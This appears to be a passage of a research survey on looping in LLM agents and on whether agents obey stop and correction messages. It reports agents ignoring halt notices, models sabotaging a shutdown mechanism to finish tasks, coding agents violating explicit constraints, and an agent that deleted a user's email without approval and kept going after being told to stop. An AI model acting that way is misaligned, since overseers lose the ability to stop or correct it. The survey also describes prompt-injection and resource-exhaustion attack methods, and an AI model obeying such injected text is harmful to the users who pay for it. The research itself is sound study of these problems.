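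Summarisation reduced loops here but roughly doubled the loop rate of Qwen3-8B on CodeGym. The difference may be due to what the summaries removed. In CodeGym, the harness summarised whenever the history exceeded 4,096 tokens, so it often discarded useful records of completed work. When an agent is already close to a loop, more of its history is repetitive, and a summary can remove the repetition while keeping the facts. If this explanation is right, a harness should summarise in response to a warning and keep a record of what the agent has tried.

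### How much of a run a loop takes up

A loop rate treats a run with one wasted call like a run with fifty. *TIDE* (2026), a method for analysing agent runs, instead measures the share of actions that an agent spends in loops. It defines a cycle as a series of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, with no smaller cycle inside it. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one. A cycle counts as a loop only if it immediately repeats the cycle before it, so going back once to try something else does not count. The loop ratio is

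LR = actions in repeated cycles / all actions

Suppose an agent moves left and then right three times in a row, then makes four useful moves. The first left-right pair is a cycle but not yet a loop. The next two pairs repeat it, so four of the ten moves are repetitions and the loop ratio is 40%.

The table shows some of the ratios for three test environments. In BlocksWorld the agent rearranges stacks of blocks, in FrozenLake it crosses a grid while avoiding holes, and in WebShop it looks for products in a simulated online shop.

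| Model | BlocksWorld | FrozenLake | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 51.0% | 63.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 15.8% | 32.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 28.5% | 9.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 1.0% | 37.7% | 5.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 5.2% | 1.4% | 35.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.0% | 0.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

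The high ratios come mostly from small models, and newer models have since replaced all of these. *TIDE* concludes that larger models in the same family loop less. This is true of Qwen3 in BlocksWorld and WebShop, but in FrozenLake the larger non-thinking Qwen3 model looped slightly more than the smaller one. Written reasoning reduced Qwen3-4B's loops in FrozenLake and WebShop but increased them in BlocksWorld.

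In some tests, agents that operate a screen spent a large share of their actions in loops. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for this purpose, spent 44.8% of its actions in loops on a set of Android tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a larger model from early 2025, spent 1.4% on one set of desktop tasks and 21.6% on another. For four of the five systems analysed more closely, about half of the looping actions were clicks. A likely cause is that the agent misjudges the position of a button, clicks beside it, sees the same screen and clicks there again.

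*TIDE* also found lower action entropy during loops than at other times. This alone is weak evidence about what causes loops, because a model becomes more certain of an action after repeating it. The decline that Duan, Shieh and colleagues measured is more informative because it came before the first repetition.

Looping runs fail more often, but this doesn't show that loops cause the failures, because hard tasks could make both more likely. In the CodeGym tests with compaction, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rates were 41% and 13%. These are among the newest models with published rates, but the harness summarised their history at only 1,400 tokens, far less than an agent would normally keep.

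Training an agent not to loop provides a better test. Chen and colleagues collected cases in which an agent repeated a call and later did something else, and trained the model to prefer the later action. With compaction, this reduced the loop rate of Qwen3-8B from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For Qwen3-32B, the loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Loops therefore seem to cause some of the larger model's failures but few of the smaller model's.

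The training also made Qwen3-8B more likely to finish. At points where the original model had looped, the trained model submitted a final answer in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%. An agent that stops sooner wastes fewer steps, even if its answer is wrong.

### How often agents recover by themselves

Duan, Shieh and colleagues describe recovery from an action loop as rare. Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, measured recovery in a game in which a model must get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. The model has 30 steps, and at each one it sees the current page's title, up to 50 links, the target and the pages it has visited. The shortest route takes 3 or 4 links in easy games, 5 or 6 in medium games and 7 or 8 in hard ones.

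A game contains a loop if the model visits any page more than once. The recovery rate is the share of games with a loop that the model still wins. Nobody sends the model a message or otherwise intervenes during these games.

| Difficulty | Model | Games with a loop | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Gemini 3 | 13% | 62% |
| Medium | Kimi K2 | 73% | 29% |
| Medium | Llama-3.3-70B | 73% | 17% |
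| Hard | Gemini 3 | 86% | 10% |
| Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 12% |

Ziomek and colleagues also give a figure of 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, but this conflicts with their other results. Claude won 18 of the 100 hard games, and only 8 games had no loop, so it must have won at least 10 of the 92 games with a loop. This is consistent with the figure of 12%.

Gemini 3 recovered from most of its loops in easy games and from very few in hard ones. The 90% of hard games counted as not recovered include any in which the model left a loop but then ran out of steps, which a detour is more likely to cause when the route is long. Returning to an earlier page can also be the right decision after a dead end. The maximum number of visits to a single page helps distinguish these cases. In hard games, this maximum averaged 7.1 for GPT-5 Nano and 6.2 for Kimi K2, which is too many for ordinary backtracking.

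Ziomek and colleagues also found that models with more loops won fewer games, but their broad definition of a loop makes this almost inevitable. To lose without a loop, a model would have to visit a new page at each of its 30 steps. The definition also helps explain why Gemini loops so often here but almost never in *TIDE*, where only an immediate repetition of the same cycle counts.

Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 often stay in a loop even after identifying it in their written reasoning. Ziomek and colleagues read 18 games by each model and found loops in about two thirds of them. In nearly all of these games, the model wrote that it had returned to an earlier page, but it often kept alternating between neighbouring pages until the game ended.

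In one game, Gemini 3 was looking for the Indian village of Rojhuwas. It went from the page on Rewari, the district headquarters, to the page on Bawal, the subdistrict, because that page might list the village. The Bawal page had no link to the village, so Gemini 3 returned to the Rewari page, which might also list it. Apart from a few detours, it alternated between the two pages from step 8 to step 30. In another game, it went from "Parthenon" to "Athens" at steps 9 and 15, giving almost the same reason both times. At step 26, it noted that Athens had led to loops, chose "Ephesus" instead and won.

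The prompt in this game lists the visited pages but includes none of the model's earlier reasoning, so Gemini could not have copied its argument for Athens. It must have produced the argument again from the same page and target. A model can therefore repeat an action without copying its earlier text, because the same situation can lead it to the same choice.

### When wrong feedback helps

If an agent loops because it keeps seeing the same situation, changing what it sees might end the loop, even if the new information is wrong. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) found some evidence for this with a mechanical puzzle called the Lockbox. The puzzle has four movable parts, and the position of each determines which others can move. The agent has 20 steps to move one particular part and must work out the dependencies by trial and error.

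They first used OpenAI's o1 to direct a robot arm. The model solved the puzzle in 80% of trials, whether it received camera images or an exact description of the parts. It reached that success rate after 11 steps with ordinary colour images and 15 with the exact description, even though it misread about 22% of the changes in the images and only 5% of those in the description. With ten trials per condition, a difference of four steps could easily be chance.

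The researchers therefore ran a simulation with GPT-4o in which they reported the opposite of an action's true outcome with a fixed probability. For instance, if a part had moved, they might report that it hadn't. They tested seven probabilities between 0% and 60%, with 30 trials each. GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials when all reports were correct. The success rate was highest when 40% of the reports were wrong, at roughly two thirds of trials (about 2.85 times as high), and declined at higher error rates.

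Zenkri and Brock counted an action loop whenever a sequence of at least three actions occurred twice in the same trial. With correct reports, about 80% of trials contained such a loop. The share was lowest at an error rate of 40%, about 26% below its starting value. Conditions with fewer loops tended to have more success (correlation −0.69).

A plausible explanation is that a failed attempt leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the agent gets the same description and makes the same choice. A false report breaks this pattern. But the researchers varied only the reports, so the experiment doesn't show that fewer loops caused the higher success rate. Both models are also old, and Zenkri and Brock caution that newer ones may behave differently.

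GPT-4o did best when 40% of the reports about whether a part had moved were wrong. Reports that were wrong half the time would provide no information, so at 40% the model could learn very little from its actions. The puzzle has only four parts, so varied guesses can succeed by chance, while a consistent but mistaken plan fails every time. Random errors would probably do more harm in a task such as repairing a program, where the agent needs accurate test results to know what to change.

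## Loops caused on purpose by an attacker

False reports helped GPT-4o leave its loops in the Lockbox puzzle, but misleading text can also put a model into a loop. An attacker may want this because a looping model runs up someone else's bill and occupies hardware that other users need. A loop that includes tool calls can also repeat their effects, such as sending the same email many times. Security researchers call an attack that exhausts a service's resources denial of service, or denial of wallet if the main damage is the bill.

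### What the attacker can write and who pays

The simplest attacker is a user who types a prompt. Hammouri and colleagues give the example of a customer service chatbot on a website, where the company running the site pays for the output. Someone who attacks a model through their own paid account mostly wastes their own money, unless the loop also slows the service for others.

An agent reads emails, web pages and files, so an attacker who can write any of these can place instructions in the agent's context. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Some attackers may also control a tool that the agent uses. *From Shield to Target* (2026), a paper on denial-of-service attacks, points out that this is a much stronger capability than inserting text into content the agent fetches. A successful attack through a tool therefore doesn't show that the author of a web page could do the same.

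Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, consider an attacker who controls the results of a remote tool that the victim has already connected. This attacker can't change the user's task, the harness or the spending limits, and has no access to the victim's account. But each result stays in the context, so the victim pays for it again with every later request. If the first request has P tokens, each result has T tokens and the agent makes N requests, the total input is

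N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

With P = 1,000 and T = 500, ten requests use 32,500 input tokens and forty use 430,000. Four times as many requests therefore need about 13 times as much input, though providers may charge less for text they have recently processed.

Of 69 attack sessions with a known price, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025, but the ordinary sessions had a different task, so the comparison is rough. The amounts are small, although an attacker who controlled a popular tool could affect many sessions at once.

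### Prompts that cause text loops

In 2024, Hammouri and colleagues used an automatic search to generate 10,000 prompts of three tokens each for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Of these, 1,512 (15%) produced non-halting output. They also designed prompts by hand and tested them on five popular models. Success rates ranged from 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 97% for GPT-4o, both of which have since been replaced by newer models.

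*LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that aims to make a model write until it reaches its output limit. Earlier attacks tried to make the end token less likely, which becomes harder as the output grows. LoopLLM instead relies on self-reinforcement, the tendency of repeated text to make further repetition more likely. In chat models, repetition in the user's message did not lower the entropy of the answer, but a few repetitions in the answer lowered it quickly. The attack therefore searches for a short addition to an ordinary request that makes the model start repeating itself in its answer. This search requires access to the model's weights.

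Li, Liu and colleagues tested 12 open models on 100 ordinary requests and capped the outputs at 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, depending on the model. The attack has two versions, one meant to make the model repeat a single token and the other a phrase. With the single-token version, the average output exceeded 90% of the cap in eight models and reached 70% to 83% in the other four. The strongest earlier method produced outputs averaging 18% to 69% of the cap. The researchers compare their result with 20% for earlier methods, but that figure seems to be a success rate rather than an output length.

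They ran each prompt 16 times and counted it as successful if at least three outputs reached the cap. Depending on the model, 46% to 100% of the single-token prompts succeeded, compared with at most 4% of the ordinary requests.

Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's weights, so the researchers also tested whether prompts transfer between models. Prompts optimised on two Llama 3 models together succeeded in 43% of cases on DeepSeek-V3 and 37% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 22% and 10% for prompts optimised on a single Llama 3 model. The attack was much weaker on these two commercial models than on most of the open ones. Even with the prompts optimised on two models, outputs averaged only about 900 tokens with a cap of 2,048, so more than half must have ended before the cap.

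### Text that keeps agents busy

Attackers can also cause action loops. *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that inserts an instruction to repeat the previous action. The 144 test cases ran in an emulator, where a second model produced the tool results. The instruction raised the failure rate from 15.3% to 59.4% for agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% for GPT-4, and from 10.5% to 88.1% for Claude 2. A failure here means that the agent judged its task unfinished, so these rates do not count loops directly.

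In the emulator, the instruction was part of the user's request, which an outsider can rarely edit. The researchers therefore also built two working agents, one for email and one for data files. Instructions in the user's request succeeded in 90% of cases with the email agent and 85% with the data agent. Instructions in a received email succeeded in only 20% of cases, and instructions in a data file never did. But when the attacker controlled the data agent's input and that agent sent its results to the email agent, the email agent malfunctioned in 80% of cases.

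In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of spread in groups of agents, using an instruction that each agent repeats and passes to its neighbours. They counted an agent as blocked once it kept giving the same response. The attack blocked 63% to 100% of the agents in groups of three and 30% to 92% in groups of ten, depending on the model and the framework. This is fairly direct evidence that a loop can make agents unavailable, but the agents were talking freely, so we don't know how much useful work such an attack would prevent.

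An attacker can also prolong a run without asking for repetition. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to convince agents that a finished task was still incomplete. They tested eight models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 60 tasks with simulated tools. The agents took 3.57 times as many steps as usual on average, and up to 25 times as many. In tests with simpler, fixed texts, runs on mathematics problems were harder to prolong than runs on history questions, probably because an agent can check a mathematical answer.

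Xu, Zhu and colleagues report success for 86.3% of the combinations of model and task. But they counted a combination as a success if an attack doubled the number of steps even once in 20 rounds, each with up to three attempts. The method also used records of the agent's failed runs to improve the next attempt, and someone who only plants text on a web page would not normally see those records.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a tool withholds its real result until the agent has made a series of long calls. The six models tested usually still completed the task, so a user might notice only the delay. In the most extreme case, the average output rose from 87 to 57,255 tokens per request, a factor of 658. The attack slowed other work on the same hardware by about half and filled 35% to 74% of the memory reserved for key-value caches, which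 is typically less than 1% full in normal use.

### What ended the attacked runs

None of these experiments tested whether an agent would obey a stop message during a loop, but they show that long output alone is poor evidence that a model can't be stopped. In LoopLLM, an attack succeeds when the output reaches the cap, which then ends the output. "Non-halting" describes what a model would do if the software never stopped drawing tokens. Hammouri and colleagues expect a web application would probably report a timeout or a length error.

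The action loops in *Breaking Agents* were meant to last until the harness reached its step limit. *LoopTrap* describes its loops as unbounded, but it mainly measures how many steps the agent takes before terminating, so those runs ended too. The agents in *Beyond Max Tokens* usually finished once the tool released its result.

An agent that repeats an action because injected text tells it to is following an attacker's instruction. A stop message from the user would conflict with that instruction. If the agent ignored the message, it might have done so because it gave priority to the injected text, rather than because it was repeating an action.

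Of these studies, Zhang, Tan and colleagues' came closest to testing a new message, in a small experiment on memory. They gave an agent ten new instructions while its conversation history still contained a successful attack. The agent behaved normally every time, and also when they repeated the original request without the injected text. A new message can therefore redirect an agent after a loop has ended, even if the record of the loop is still in its context, but this doesn't show that the same message would have worked during the loop.

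### How well defences work

The simplest defence against a text loop is to end the output when one token repeats too many times in a row. Li, Liu and colleagues found that this reduced the success rate of their single-token attack on Llama-3.1-8B from 93% to 14%. The success rate of their phrase attack only fell from 79% to 76%, because no single token repeats in a row. They suggest monitoring entropy instead. Average entropy was 0.08 for the single-token attack and 0.15 for the phrase attack, compared with 0.28 for ordinary answers, but they did not measure how many attacks or legitimate answers this would stop.

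Asking a model to recognise an attack worked poorly. In *Breaking Agents*, a model that checked the full request for signs of a deliberate malfunction detected 20% of the attempts to cause a loop. When it looked for harmful instructions or policy violations instead, it detected none. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, probably because each call looked like a necessary part of the task.

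Caps on resource use don't depend on recognising an attack. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found that caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost, but the attack tended to use up whatever the caps allowed. Zhang, Xia and colleagues combined limits on total tokens, context growth, tool calls and spending. This combination stopped all 41 recorded attacks in replays at strict, moderate and relaxed settings. In live tests, it stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next model call, and a limit on message size had already stopped the other two.

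Legitimate work can also exceed such limits. The moderate setting capped consecutive steps with tool calls at five, which interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows that needed 8 to 12 steps. When the researchers made this cap depend on how fast the context was growing, it interrupted none of the 60, and the combined limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. In a separate test, a fixed spending limit of $0.10 cut off nine of 24 legitimate tasks, each after the agent had reached nine of ten milestones.

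In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) divide a task into subtasks and give each one a token budget based on ordinary runs. A retry doesn't renew the budget, but the harness keeps a limited reserve for recovering from failures. They tested this on customer service tasks and similar workflows. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Average tokens without budgets | Average tokens with budgets | Change in task success |
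|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | none |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Extra text in up to four tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The budgets saved 76.9% of the tokens in the attack with a very large result but only 5.1% in the attack with timeout errors, which was meant to cause loops. The errors had raised token use by only 22%, which left little excess to remove. Four errors evidently weren't enough to put this agent into a long loop, so the test doesn't show how well the budgets would contain one.

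Timeouts can also lead to repeated side effects. If a payment tool doesn't respond, the payment may still have gone through, in which case a retry would pay twice. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the harness first checks a trusted record of what happened and allows a retry only if the action didn't take place. If the outcome remains unknown, it forbids the retry. The experiments measured token use, task success and recovery, so they don't show how many duplicate actions this rule prevents.

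## Whether working agents obey messages to stop or change course

To tell what a loop changes, we first need to know how agents respond to stop and correction messages when they are working normally.

An agent may not notice a message, for example because it comes at the end of a long tool result. It may notice the message and carry on regardless, which is a failure to obey. Or it may accept the message but still deliver a result based on the old request, which is a failure to adapt. A stop message works if the agent notices and obeys it, while a correction also requires the agent to adapt. Making a message more prominent only helps the agent notice it.

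### A halt during a server check

The server experiment described in the first section measured separately whether agents noticed a message and whether they obeyed it. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam asked agents to run a health check that typically takes four commands. Partway through, the agent received a notice to run no more commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The last two rows of the table come from a later run of the same experiment.

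| Model | Place of the notice | Trials | Agent mentioned the halt | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 20 | 19 | 16 |

In the first 40 trials, the two OpenAI models ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the notice, roughly the rest of the task. When the notice was in the conversation, they tended to finish the check and write the summary before mentioning the halt, sometimes with an apology. Moving the notice from the command output to the conversation therefore made the models notice it but didn't make them more likely to obey it.

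Gemini 2.5 Flash usually mentioned the halt notice and stopped. It completed the whole check in all ten runs without a notice, so it did not tend to stop early on its own. In at least three trials, however, it mentioned the halt but still ran more commands.

Munirathinam also tried six models on a simulated task, mainly to test a harness that ends the run by itself. Without that harness, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 trials. The other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most 5 of 20 trials, and in 8 of 100 combined. Gemini therefore accounts for 20 of the 28 stops behind the overall rate of 23%. Claude Sonnet 5 is much newer than GPT-4o, so poor compliance with stop messages in tool output is not limited to models from 2024.

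Ignoring such a notice can be reasonable. Attackers also place instructions in tool output, and a model that has learned to treat this output as data will ignore a genuine order to stop along with an injected one. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the same models often obeyed a different notice, also delivered through a tool, that the system prohibited automated access. They received it when they connected to the server, before they had run any commands. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11.

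GPT-4o-mini always obeyed the login notice and never obeyed the halt notice during the task, while Gemini did better during the task. Munirathinam attributes the OpenAI models' behaviour to a drive to finish a task once they have started it. That fits the results, but the two notices also differed in wording and prominence. The login notice was the first thing the agent saw, whereas the halt notice came after the figures it was looking for.

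Distrust of tool output also can't explain why the OpenAI models ignored the halt notice in the conversation. But that notice still began with a line of code and was addressed to any "automated/LLM agent" reading it. A plain "please stop" from the user might have worked better.

Tests that Perez summarises also show a preference for finishing the task. Some leading models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete their work, even when told to allow the shutdown.

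### What 20 trials can show

An agent that never stops in 20 trials might still stop occasionally. If it stops with probability p, the chance of seeing no stops in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% confidence intervals in this experiment exclude any p for which that chance is below 2.5%, so the highest value they allow is

p_max = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The upper limit on the stopping rate is 17% for GPT-4o-mini's 20 trials in the later run. It is 9% for all 40 of the original trials, but only if both models and both positions of the notice share the same stopping rate. Each model received the notice in the conversation only ten times, so its stopping rate there could be as high as 31%. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 trials, which gives an interval from 56% to 94%. This doesn't overlap with GPT-4o-mini's interval, so the difference between the two models is very unlikely to be chance.

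These intervals cover only the uncertainty from repeating the same experiment, not the uncertainty from using other tasks or wordings, which is probably larger. When the notice arrived, the agent had only two or three harmless commands left to run. An agent that runs those and then reports the halt counts as a failure, as does one that would have kept deleting files for another hour. Munirathinam acknowledges that some agents may have been wrapping up, and that a longer task could change the results in either direction.

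### Interrupting a model while it reasons

The server agents received their notice between two outputs. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, instead interrupted models in the middle of their written reasoning. They first let a model reason about a question q to the end, then cut the reasoning r at a fraction X of its length, between 10% and 90%. They inserted an interruption i at the cut and had the model continue from there:

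M(q, r_(:X), i) → (r′, a′)

Here r_(:X) is the reasoning up to the cut, r′ is the reasoning after it, and a′ is the final answer. This requires control over generation, which providers of closed models do not offer, so the main tests used three open models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2) on mathematics and programming problems.

In a hard interrupt, the software inserts the marker that closes the reasoning, so the model has to begin its answer. This doesn't reliably make the model finish sooner. After early interrupts on difficult problems, the models often continued to reason inside the answer, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage, and some answers were up to ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, the models moved their reasoning into code comments. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, sometimes answered straight away and then wrote its reasoning instead of an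 end token. Accuracy mostly rose with the amount of reasoning the model had completed before the interrupt.

A soft interrupt is a request, such as "Please answer faster", that lets the model continue reasoning. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally shortened their output, while Magistral changed little. When the request came near the end, the output sometimes grew longer because the model discussed the request. Accuracy stayed about the same on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on hard ones.

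Much of this loss came from what Wu and colleagues call panic, in which a model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining context. They attribute up to 80% of the lost performance to panic, and over 90% of the new errors when the request came at the 30% mark. In these cases the model complied too strongly with a request to hurry by almost stopping, which would have been a success if the message had told it to stop.

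The third kind of interruption was an update that changed the problem. In one programming problem, for example, a jury awarded scores from 0 to y, and the update corrected the range to 1 to y. Wu and colleagues checked that the models almost never reached the right answer without the update. Late updates reduced performance by up to 60%.

About 80% of the errors after updates at the 30% mark involved self-doubt, in which the model questions the update and continues with the original problem. In the jury example, the model had clearly noticed the correction, since it quoted the message and then objected that the original statement gave a different range. GPT-OSS rarely showed self-doubt.

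The way the update arrived probably contributed to the doubt. Wu and colleagues inserted it between special tags in the model's own reasoning, though the system prompt had told the model to expect updates in this form. When they added a few sentences in the model's voice saying it had verified that the update came from the user, the loss disappeared on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and shrank on the harder problems. Sending the update as a new user message also worked better than inserting it without those sentences. As with the halt in tool output, whether the model acts on a message seems to depend partly on who it thinks sent it.

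### Changing a web task partway through

A model that accepts an update to a mathematics problem only has to change its reasoning, but an agent may also have to undo actions it has already taken. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind* with InterruptBench, which adds interruptions to 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a map, an online shop and a forum. The user may add a missing requirement (an addition), correct a mistaken one (a revision) or withdraw one (a retraction).

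For each task, the researchers first ran the agent on the initial request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run up to 60% of its length, inserted the user's message and let the agent continue from there. Their main measure is the share of tasks completed within k actions after the message:

SR(k) = (1/N)·Σ_i [τ_i ≤ k]

N is the number of tasks, and τ_i is the number of actions the agent needed after the message in task i. A matched set of runs received no message, but the researchers still judged them against the user's final request. These runs show how often an agent would have succeeded by carrying on as before. The table gives the final success rates for additions, calculated from the published task counts.

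| Model | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% |

All six models therefore acted on the message in a substantial share of tasks. Most successes came within ten actions. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was about 50% by the tenth action and rose only another five points by the thirtieth.

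Revisions are a stricter test, because an agent that sticks to the mistaken request is very unlikely to succeed. Most models' success rates stayed close to zero without the message. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 50% after about 15 actions. Retractions are less informative because agents that never received the message often succeeded anyway, even though Zou and colleagues designed every message to change the correct answer.

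Claude Opus 4.5 failed 45% of the tasks with additions, but it would probably have failed some of these even if the user had stated the full request at the start. The matched runs can't show how many, because the agent lacks information it needs in those runs.

In one failed run, the agent was comparing the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University on a map when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland. An agent can acknowledge this message but leave the old starting point in the "From" field, and so report times for the wrong route. In the successful run, the agent changed the field, had the map recalculate the route and reported the new difference between the two times.

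Updates also used extra computation when they didn't help. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed some tasks with additions both with and without the message. On those tasks, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens with the message but took only about one more action, so a long reply to a correction doesn't show that the agent has adapted.

### Newer models and outdated requests

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested five models from 2026 on 181 web tasks in which the user revises the request. Each revision was sent when the agent reached a particular stage, such as seeing the first search results. In a subset of tasks, agents reached the first such stage on average 57% of the way through a run, close to InterruptBench's 60%. But on the same task, the earliest and latest agents typically reached it 36 percentage points apart. A message sent at a fixed 60% can therefore reach one agent while it is still searching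 and another when it has almost finished, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

A language model judged whether the agent's next few actions suited the revised request. It found that they did for 67% to 69% of the revisions with every agent model, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The table's second and third columns show how much of a revision the final result satisfied, depending on whether those first actions suited the request.

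| Model | After a suitable response | After an unsuitable response | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 68% | 64% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72% | 70% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 61% | 58% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 63% | 37% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 47% | 28% |

An agent's immediate response is a poor predictor of the final result. Many agents started well and then violated the revised requirement, while many others appeared not to respond but satisfied it later. Errors by the judging model may have made the difference between these groups look smaller than it was. A slow response to a correction may do no harm, but an agent that takes ten more actions before it obeys a stop message has failed to stop in time.

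Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also made the comparison that InterruptBench lacks. On 30 tasks with added requirements, they gave agents all the requirements either at the start or gradually. Scores were higher with gradual delivery in 32% of the comparisons, lower in 28% and the same in 40%. So adding requirements during a run is not harmful in itself, and many of the failures in such tests are probably ordinary task failures.

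Replacing requirements seems harder. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks into conversations in which the user changes or withdraws parts of the request before the agent acts. As the amount of outdated information grew, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384. Across eight models, fully correct solutions were also less common than when the user gave the same final task in a single message.

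A simpler experiment in *When Context Changes* (2026) suggests why. Its prompts assign a value to a variable and later overwrite it, sometimes dozens of times, before asking for the current value. In 331 of 333 failures, the model returned an old value. Matched prompts of the same length without overwriting caused no errors, so context length was not the problem. The old values are still in the context, and the model has to work out that they no longer apply. An agent's original request likewise stays in the context after the user changes it.

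This suggests restating the whole request instead of sending only the change. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues merged the original request and its revisions into one instruction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average score rose from 0.647 to 0.718, and it needed fewer steps. Deleting the history of its actions barely affected the score, and resetting the browser lowered it to 0.586 because the agent lost useful progress. Zhang, Cao and colleagues achieved a similar improvement, from 0.367 to 0.467, by having the system list the requirements still in force before answering.

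Other recent tests also suggest that agents have difficulty changing a plan. In *DeskCraft* (2026), which tests agents on professional desktop software, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4 handled specific corrections better than interruptions that required a new plan. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests voice agents that can listen while they speak. One of them, GPT Live 1.0, responded to 92.5% of questions about the status of its work but succeeded in only 15% of cases where the user changed the request. The agent evidently heard most of what the user said, so hearing was probably not the main problem.

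### Corrections in real coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding agent sessions that programmers agreed to share. In the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected after it had finished in 45.7%, for instance by correcting it or reporting that something didn't work. The median turn took about 20 seconds, so users often have little time to send a message while the agent is working, but the longest turns lasted almost an hour.

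These figures measure how often users were dissatisfied, not whether the agent then did as it was told. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined such objections in more detail in 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier version of the SWE-chat collection. They used GPT-5.4 to identify 16,118 episodes in which an agent had departed from what the developer said or wanted. In 38% of these, the agent had violated an explicit constraint. Some agents kept doing so after repeated objections, for example by asking for confirmation when the developer had told them not to.

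The resolution was visible in only 9% of the study's episodes. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. In 3% the agent corrected itself, and in the rest the developer took over. Coding agents therefore often respond to corrections, but we can't tell from the study how often, because so few resolutions were visible. The study reports the 91% as the share of visible resolutions that required the developer to object, which is easy to misread as a rate of ignored corrections.

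Tang and colleagues attributed 36% of the episodes to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and only 4% to it losing track of earlier context. This comparison is uncertain because the first category was also a catch-all, and GPT-5.4's labels for causes matched those of human experts only 72% of the time. Episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but violations of explicit constraints made up a growing share of them.

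SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had OpenClaw go through her email inbox in February 2026. She had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval, but it began deleting messages. She sent a message from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to her computer to end it. The harness had probably dropped her first instruction when it compacted the context. Although the case is well documented, the reason the stop message failed is less clear. The model may have read and ignored it, or the message may still have been waiting in a queue. When Yue asked afterwards, the agent replied that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence that the instruction was in its context during the deletions, because her question had just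 put it back there.

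## Whether a loop makes an agent less responsive to messages

The doubt about whether Yue's message had reached the model applies to any looping agent that seems to ignore one, so timing comes first.

### When a message reaches the model

During a text loop, a message usually waits outside the context until the output ends, which may not happen before the token cap. If the cap is M tokens, the user sends the message after m tokens, and the model writes v tokens per second, the wait is

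(M − m) / v

If a loop runs to a cap of 32,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, a message sent at token 2,000 waits ten minutes. Long outputs delay messages even without a loop. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on average for each of their programming problems.

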